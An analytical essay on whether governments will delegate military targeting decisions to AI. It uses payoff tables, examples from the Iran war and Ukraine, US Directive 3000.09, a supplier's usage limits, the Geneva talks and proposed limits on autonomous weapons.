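Even governments that would rather keep people in charge might delegate decisions to machines because they fear a rival will. Game theory can show when that fear is enough to make them delegate. Suppose two armed forces, A and B, each choose whether people or machines decide what to attack. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

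| | B keeps people deciding | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps people deciding | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B leaves decisions to people, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by holding back. A does better by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because A would delegate even if it were certain that B would not.

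Now suppose that delegating alone pays only 2.5, perhaps because the machines hit the wrong things and allies object. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back as well. Mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual delegation, since a side that expects the other to delegate still prefers 2 to 1. The result depends on trust. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, and d the payoff for delegating alone. Restraint is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) to A and delegation is worth dq + 2(1 − q), so A should hold back if

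q > 1/(4 − d)

With d at 2.5, A must be more than two-thirds sure of B. If the loss from delegating alone were only 1, being one-third sure would be enough.

The usual argument for delegation can't show which game governments are in, because it only covers the case where a rival has already delegated. Delegating is the best reply to such a rival in both games. The games differ in whether a government gains by delegating when its rival has not. The Cipher Brief argues that an enemy who removes the human step will act at machine speed while everyone else waits for a person, and gives cyberattacks as an example. According to an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to its first known exploitation fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, so a defender who takes a week to approve a repair clearly has a problem.

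Summers argues that automated targeting could give Western countries a tactical gain but damage their alliances, which depend partly on a reputation for lawful and accountable force. Summers also describes good oversight as a source of advantage. If that holds even against an enemy who has delegated, the payoff for holding back might be 2.5 instead of 1. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the enemy did, so it would not depend on trust. Summers supports this with reasoning about alliances and does not cite a war in which the side with better oversight did better.

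Combat evidence on the payoffs is thin and differs by task:

- Automatic guns against incoming missiles pay whatever the enemy does, and a navy loses little when its rival has them too. There is hardly any dilemma.
- Target lock also pays regardless of the enemy's choice, because it defeats jamming. A person still picks the target, so it isn't delegation of the decision in the table.
- For choosing targets, the best case is Russia, which seems to have delegated on a larger scale than Ukraine. It has extended the technology from the V2U to the cheaper Molniya, so its commanders probably think it pays. Nobody has published hit rates that would show whether they are right.
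- Automating a nuclear launch pays so badly, given the cost of a false alarm, that restraint should need little trust.

The payoffs for letting machines choose targets may therefore differ from one government to another. Russia probably loses less than a NATO country would when a machine kills civilians by mistake, so it may face the first set of payoffs while its opponents face the second. One government with the first set is enough to break mutual restraint, because its opponents know it will delegate regardless of what they do. Unless Summers is right about the value of oversight, their best reply is to delegate too.

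American documents show little trust in rivals. President Trump wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The April doctrine also cites rivals' advances in AI as a reason full autonomy may become necessary. A Chinese officer who reads Bloomberg's report of that doctrine has reason to suspect the same of the United States, regardless of what the army's newspaper prints about human command. If the real payoffs are those of the second game, this suspicion could produce the outcome both sides fear.

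Restraint can last even in the prisoner's dilemma if the game repeats and each side can see what the other did. A side that abandons restraint gains 1 point once and then loses 1 point in every later round, so restraint is worthwhile if each round counts at least half as much as the one before. The second condition is harder to meet. Some V2U drones had no modem, which revealed that no one was approving their targets, but a drone with a modem looks the same whether or not someone does.

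### A judgement for each technology

Soviet, American and Chinese planners all wanted command software that would connect sensors to weapons long before they could build it, but many of the working systems emerged from battlefield pressure. Delta and Glaz/Groza came from soldiers' needs, and even Maven became useful only after soldiers had helped to revise it. The January strategy's emphasis on small teams and constant field tests suggests that Hegseth has drawn the same lesson. The case for planning is strongest on speed, because faster strikes were the software's purpose from the start.

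AI that analyses data began with Project Maven, as a response to data overload rather than to a deadline set by an enemy. Work on AI that plans operations, including the Air Force's experiments, Agent Network and the Chinese army's requests for command tools, began with officials who wanted faster or better decisions in a future war. Deliberate planning explains this work better than battlefield pressure does, although some American staff were already using language models in the war with Iran before Agent Network was launched.

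Autonomous robots have come mainly from battlefield pressure, at least in Ukraine and Russia. Jamming and the loss of operators prompted their development, and ministries later turned the results into programmes. The United States and China are now planning larger robot forces than any current battle has forced them to build, mostly citing cost, numbers and the fear of falling behind. Those forces would be too large for people to direct one attack at a time. If either country eventually lets the robots choose most of their own targets, the cause will most likely be a shortage of operators or a broken communications link.

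## What limits the pace of war

The American war with Iran has lasted more than nine months, and the front in Ukraine has hardly moved in 2026, even though software can add a target to a list in seconds. Limited missile stocks, repairs, movement under fire, old data and unclear political aims slow a war. Governments and companies have also chosen to set some limits, but few of these guarantee anyone time to decide, and outsiders can check even fewer.

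### The target list in Iran

In July 2026, after a short ceasefire collapsed, US forces spent two weeks bombing targets around the Strait of Hormuz to stop Iran attacking ships there. Admiral Cooper then recommended a halt. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Cooper said the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", which could mean the United States had run out of things to bomb anywhere in the country.

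The original report, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), supports a narrower reading. Only the Hormuz campaign's targets appear to have been exhausted, because Cooper also suggested resuming major combat next to finish the 20 percent of Operation Epic Fury's targets that US forces had never struck. If the 13,000 targets struck by April were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 remained. At Epic Fury's average pace, US forces could have hit them all in ten days.

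Cooper saw no point in continuing the bombing without a decision to return to major combat, and President Trump ordered a pause. Anadolu Agency's *CENTCOM Komutanı Cooper'ın, "hedefler tükendiği" için Hürmüz saldırılarının bitmesini istediği iddiası* (2026) reports that Trump had approved a new strike plan each day and that US forces had carried it out around midnight, local time. If software had written the plan in one minute instead of three hours, the attack would still have started around midnight.

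In early December Iran was still keeping the strait closed. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that Iran had set seven conditions for reopening it, and that a British naval centre had counted at least 17 attacks on ships in November, roughly one every two days. A country that has lost most of its missiles may still be able to attack ships at that rate.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Axios' *Trump's blurry vision of victory in Iran* (2026) had described a similar split after one month, when the military campaign had largely succeeded but the strategy had not. The strikes may well have destroyed their intended targets, but commanders can't tell software which targets to look for if they don't know what damage would make Iran give in.

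The damage from the strikes was also hard to assess. According to PBS, Trump said in late March that US forces had knocked out 90 percent of Iran's missiles and launchers, and in mid-May that 82 percent of the missiles were gone. The two figures count slightly different things, but the share still intact had apparently risen from 10 to 18 percent, which doesn't necessarily mean Iran had built more.

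### Interceptors and repairs

A shortage of interceptor missiles limited the American attack as well as the defence. General Caine warned in private that the shortage could hamper the protection of US forces and allies, Axios reports. Stars and Stripes (2026) cites CSIS estimates that 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors remained in July, about a third of the prewar stock. For THAAD, another defence against ballistic missiles, CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 interceptors remained, down from 452.

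Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that diminished stocks may force commanders to take more risks with interceptions. Suppose crews have 800 interceptors, each with an independent 90 percent chance of hitting. If they fire two at every incoming missile, they stop 99 percent, but the stock runs out after 400 missiles. If they fire one, the stock lasts for 800 missiles, but 10 percent get through. Firing faster doesn't remove this tradeoff, though software that predicted which missiles would land in empty desert could save interceptors.

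Factories replace missiles slowly. US forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks in the spring campaign, while recent production has been below 200 a year, according to Park in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The campaign used at least five years' output in less than six weeks. Stocks will not recover until late 2030, even though Congress has supported the spending. For one type of air-launched missile, it takes the Pentagon about 6 months to sign a contract, then the manufacturer 36 months to deliver the first missile and another 11 to deliver the rest of the batch.

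The shortage of long-range missiles mattered less in Iran once aircraft could drop guided bombs instead. Against an enemy with stronger air defences, US forces would have to rely on those missiles.

Repairs also limit the number of attacks. Suppose an aircraft flies for six hours, needs four to refuel and rearm, and then spends an average of 14 hours in repair. It can fly about once a day. Faster planning would not add flights if planners can work during repairs, but cutting repairs to two hours would let the aircraft fly twice a day.

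### Fast strikes and a slow front

According to CSIS's *Russia’s Grinding War in Ukraine*, Russia's army has advanced an average of 15 to 70 metres a day in its main offensives since 2024, which is slower than almost any major offensive of the past century.

Russian gains were smaller still in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* cites Institute for the Study of War calculations that Russia gained about 120 square kilometres by the end of October, compared with about 4,850 in all of 2025. The average monthly gain fell by a factor of 34. In November, Russia's net gain was about 19 square kilometres, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026), as advances near Kharkiv and Donetsk barely exceeded losses in Sumy and Dnipropetrovsk.

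On the same front, Ukrainian guns can fire within three to five minutes of a report. Such fast strikes probably help explain the slow advance. A truck that needs an hour to drive to the front is unlikely to arrive if drones can find and hit it within minutes. George Barros, an analyst at the institute, attributes Russia's failure to Ukraine's drone strikes on supply routes behind the front, which leave the troops short of ammunition and reinforcements. In 2025 Russian vehicles could drive to within about 30 kilometres of the front with little fear of attack. Russia now relies on tiny groups of infantry who try to slip past Ukrainian lines on foot while drones hunt them.

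Armies can sometimes still advance against an enemy that has drones. In September 2026 Ukraine launched an attack near Lyman that it called Operation Vivaldi. Its forces first struck supply lines and watched the Russian positions, then hit the Russian drone pilots as the main attack began. Armoured vehicles could then advance in a way they had not since early in the war. A Ukrainian general said his troops had retaken about 280 square kilometres by mid-October. Ukraine used one of its best corps and ample resources, so other units may not be able to repeat the operation.

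### The sceptics' case

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) why AI need not make wars faster. They divide a decision into data, a prediction based on the data, a judgement of how much each possible outcome matters, and an action. AI makes prediction easier, which makes data and judgement more valuable because a prediction is of little use without them.

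Software might predict with 90 percent confidence that the truck in the clearing is a missile launcher. The confidence an officer needs before firing is C/(C + L), where C is the harm of a mistaken attack and L is the harm of missing a launcher. An officer who considers the two equally bad needs 50 percent and would fire. An officer who considers the mistake 19 times worse needs 95 percent and would not. Software that reached 93 percent in a tenth of the time would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about how harmful a mistaken attack would be.

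Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to work best where data are plentiful and everyone agrees on the goal, as in much of supply and administration. An enemy can respond by attacking the data, for example with decoys, or by exploiting disputes over civilian deaths. They therefore predict long wars full of uncertainty and controversy rather than quick robotic ones. The war with Iran fits this prediction well.

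The school at Minab is the clearest case of bad data. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials say that people had probably compiled the target list over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at the entry again in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. The article appeared in March, before other officials blamed overreliance on Maven. Both accounts could be true if the software could have found the school but was not set to look for it.

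Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, warned O'Connor in an interview that AI which only copies current military tasks can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions. In his experience, militaries rarely ask for tools that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

Cameron Hunter and Bleddyn Bowen go further than Goldfarb and Lindsay. In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General* (2023), they conclude that AI is unsuited to command even at the tactical level. They argue that machine learning generalises from many past cases, whereas command depends on abduction, or finding the best explanation for a few puzzling facts. For example, if the enemy's guns fall silent, the enemy may be retreating, short of shells or preparing an assault. Wars are rare and enemies adapt, so past cases may not show which explanation is right.

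Their claim about reasoning is now weaker than their claim about data. A current language model can list several explanations for the silent guns and suggest what to observe next, much as the Chinese battalion tool identified a gap in the intelligence and recommended sending scouts. But no model has data on how an enemy will behave in a war that hasn't happened, and the models in Payne's nuclear games often misjudged their opponents.

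Sceptics in effect apply Amdahl's law to a whole campaign, arguing that speeding up one stage can save no more time than that stage takes. Suppose an army takes one day to find and strike a set of targets, then six days to learn what the strikes achieved, decide what to do next and bring up supplies. Making the first day's work instantaneous would shorten the week by only 14 percent. Attacking more targets might even make the remaining work take longer than six days.

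### Short engagements in long wars

A slow campaign can still contain engagements that are too fast for people. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire, in an invasion that lasted weeks. A ship's crew may have less than four seconds to decide how to respond to a supersonic missile. Ten such engagements would take up less than 40 seconds of a nine-month war, but each could end with the loss of a ship.

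A president can approve each day's list of targets, but the shots in a ship's defence happen too fast to approve one by one. In practice, the president can only approve the rules for them beforehand.

Limits on a campaign, such as scarce interceptors, can even shorten the time for a single decision. A crew that wants to save interceptors may wait to see where an incoming missile is heading. If it has 40 seconds to decide and waits 15, it has 25 left.

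This reply to the sceptics supports only the narrow claim about certain engagements, not the idea that whole wars will run at machine speed. Most single strikes in Ukraine still leave an operator minutes to decide. Goldfarb, Lindsay, Hunter and Bowen write mainly about command, so they could accept the reply without changing much of their argument.

### Directive 3000.09 and the ten projects

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

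The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats have said in UN talks that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people need not control every step by hand. A commander who studies an area for an hour and then sends drones to attack any launcher there might have exercised enough judgement, even if nobody looks at the launcher before the attack. The directive does not require a human in the loop, so a machine-paced engagement can comply with it.

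The directive also requires developers to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request new instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, so it does not cover the most established kind of machine-paced combat.

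Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions in the Pentagon directive because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters here because Maven recommends targets but is not a weapon, so it generally falls outside the directive even if an officer has only seconds to check a recommendation.

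The Government Accountability Office's report of 14 October 2026 found that four out of ten projects had requirements that did not match the Pentagon's non-binding principles for responsible AI. According to KJZZ, most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Identifying risks is partly a good sign, because a team that finds none in a target-recognition program probably hasn't looked hard.

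The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so ten is a small sample. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon define the duties and meeting schedule of its AI oversight office more clearly and deal with understaffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, though it had only had eight days to act.

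### When a supplier refuses

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors' use of its models in Pentagon work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the supply-chain label in a parallel case.

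The refusal did not visibly slow the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. US forces reportedly still used Claude through Maven. Anthropic's limits allowed software to recommend targets for a person to approve, so they did not restrict most of the kill chain.

The limits a supplier sets on the use of its technology matter most when the supplier is hard to replace. Palantir was able to replace Google in Project Maven, but a model on classified networks can be harder to replace because security approvals are slow. A drone can run target recognition on a cheap commercial minicomputer, so language-model companies cannot withhold this capability.

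The Pentagon's position has some merit, since voters never chose Amodei to decide which weapons the country may build. It would be more persuasive if American law itself set clear limits, because a rule that requires only an "appropriate" level of judgement leaves most of the choice to the department that wants the weapon.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and bans blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

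The experts can start from a "rolling text" that their chair introduced in 2024 and revised with them over several sessions, according to a UN transcript. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the group had already agreed on elements of an instrument, but not on its legal status.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and any one of them could block the rules because the convention works by consensus. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal treaty negotiations but failed to get consensus. Russia's objections over procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

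The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. Its *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) argues that governments have to write the rules. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

The ICRC's proposal would slow only some kinds of combat. A ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles could remain legal, under restrictions. A drone that selects soldiers as targets by itself would be illegal, and an army that obeyed the ban would have to have a person select the targets or give up the attack. Software that recommends targets to an officer would still be legal, however little time the officer had to decide. The existing laws of war apply to all of these, including the duty to take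 feasible precautions to protect civilians.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere without the countries that object. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, so a separate treaty could have many members. It would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. Members can also leave. In 2025, several of Russia's neighbours began withdrawing from the mine ban.

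### How the proposed brakes would work

Limits on area and duration reduce the number of things an autonomous weapon can hit by mistake. Suppose a group of drones searches A square kilometres for t hours. Each square kilometre contains n civilian trucks at the start, r more arrive every hour, and the software mistakes a fraction f of them for launchers. The expected number of mistakes is

E = f × A × (n + rt)

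With f at 1 percent, n at 2 and r at 1, searching 100 square kilometres for eight hours produces ten mistakes, if there are enough drones. Searching 5 square kilometres for one hour produces 0.15. Smaller limits on area and time also make it easier for the commander to know what is in the area. But the drones can still act instantly within those limits, so nobody gets time to stop a particular attack.

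A required pause would work more like the five-second halt that helped end the stock market crash of 2010. Software might stop its automatic replies after one minute until an officer renewed its permission. In the earlier example of ten-second exchanges, this would limit the growth in force to 1.8 times instead of about 300 times. But an enemy that kept attacking would gain from the pause, so an army is unlikely to accept one for missile defence.

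Hotlines let governments explain that an attack was an accident or that a machine exceeded its orders. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A call takes minutes at best, so a hotline can't interrupt exchanges that last seconds unless the machines pause first. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

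Human control of nuclear launch is the least demanding of these limits, because every government has its own reasons to want it. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such control rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it doesn't guarantee that the leader has enough time or receives sound advice.

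| Brake | What outsiders can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area and duration | A captured drone's range and battery life, and where attacks occur | Tighter limits set in software |
| Required pauses | Whether attacks stop for a time | Whether a rule or an officer's choice stopped them |
| Hotlines | Whether the other side answers | Whether the person who answers can stop the machines |
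| Human control of nuclear launch | Public promises, and some facts about where weapons are based | How a launch order travels, and what leaders read before giving it |

Physical limits are the easiest to verify. A drone with a 20-minute battery can't search for targets for eight hours, whatever its software permits. Software limits are much harder to verify, because an army could change them minutes after an inspector left. Captured drones can reveal some violations, as when Ukrainian analysts found that the V2U's recognition software had been trained to pick out people.

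Weapons could keep a sealed record of each attack, showing who approved it, what that person saw and for how long. After an incident, a government could show the record to inspectors without revealing how the rest of the weapon works. Governments would have to agree on a design that they couldn't alter afterwards. If a drone exploded, its record would be lost unless the drone had already sent a copy by radio.
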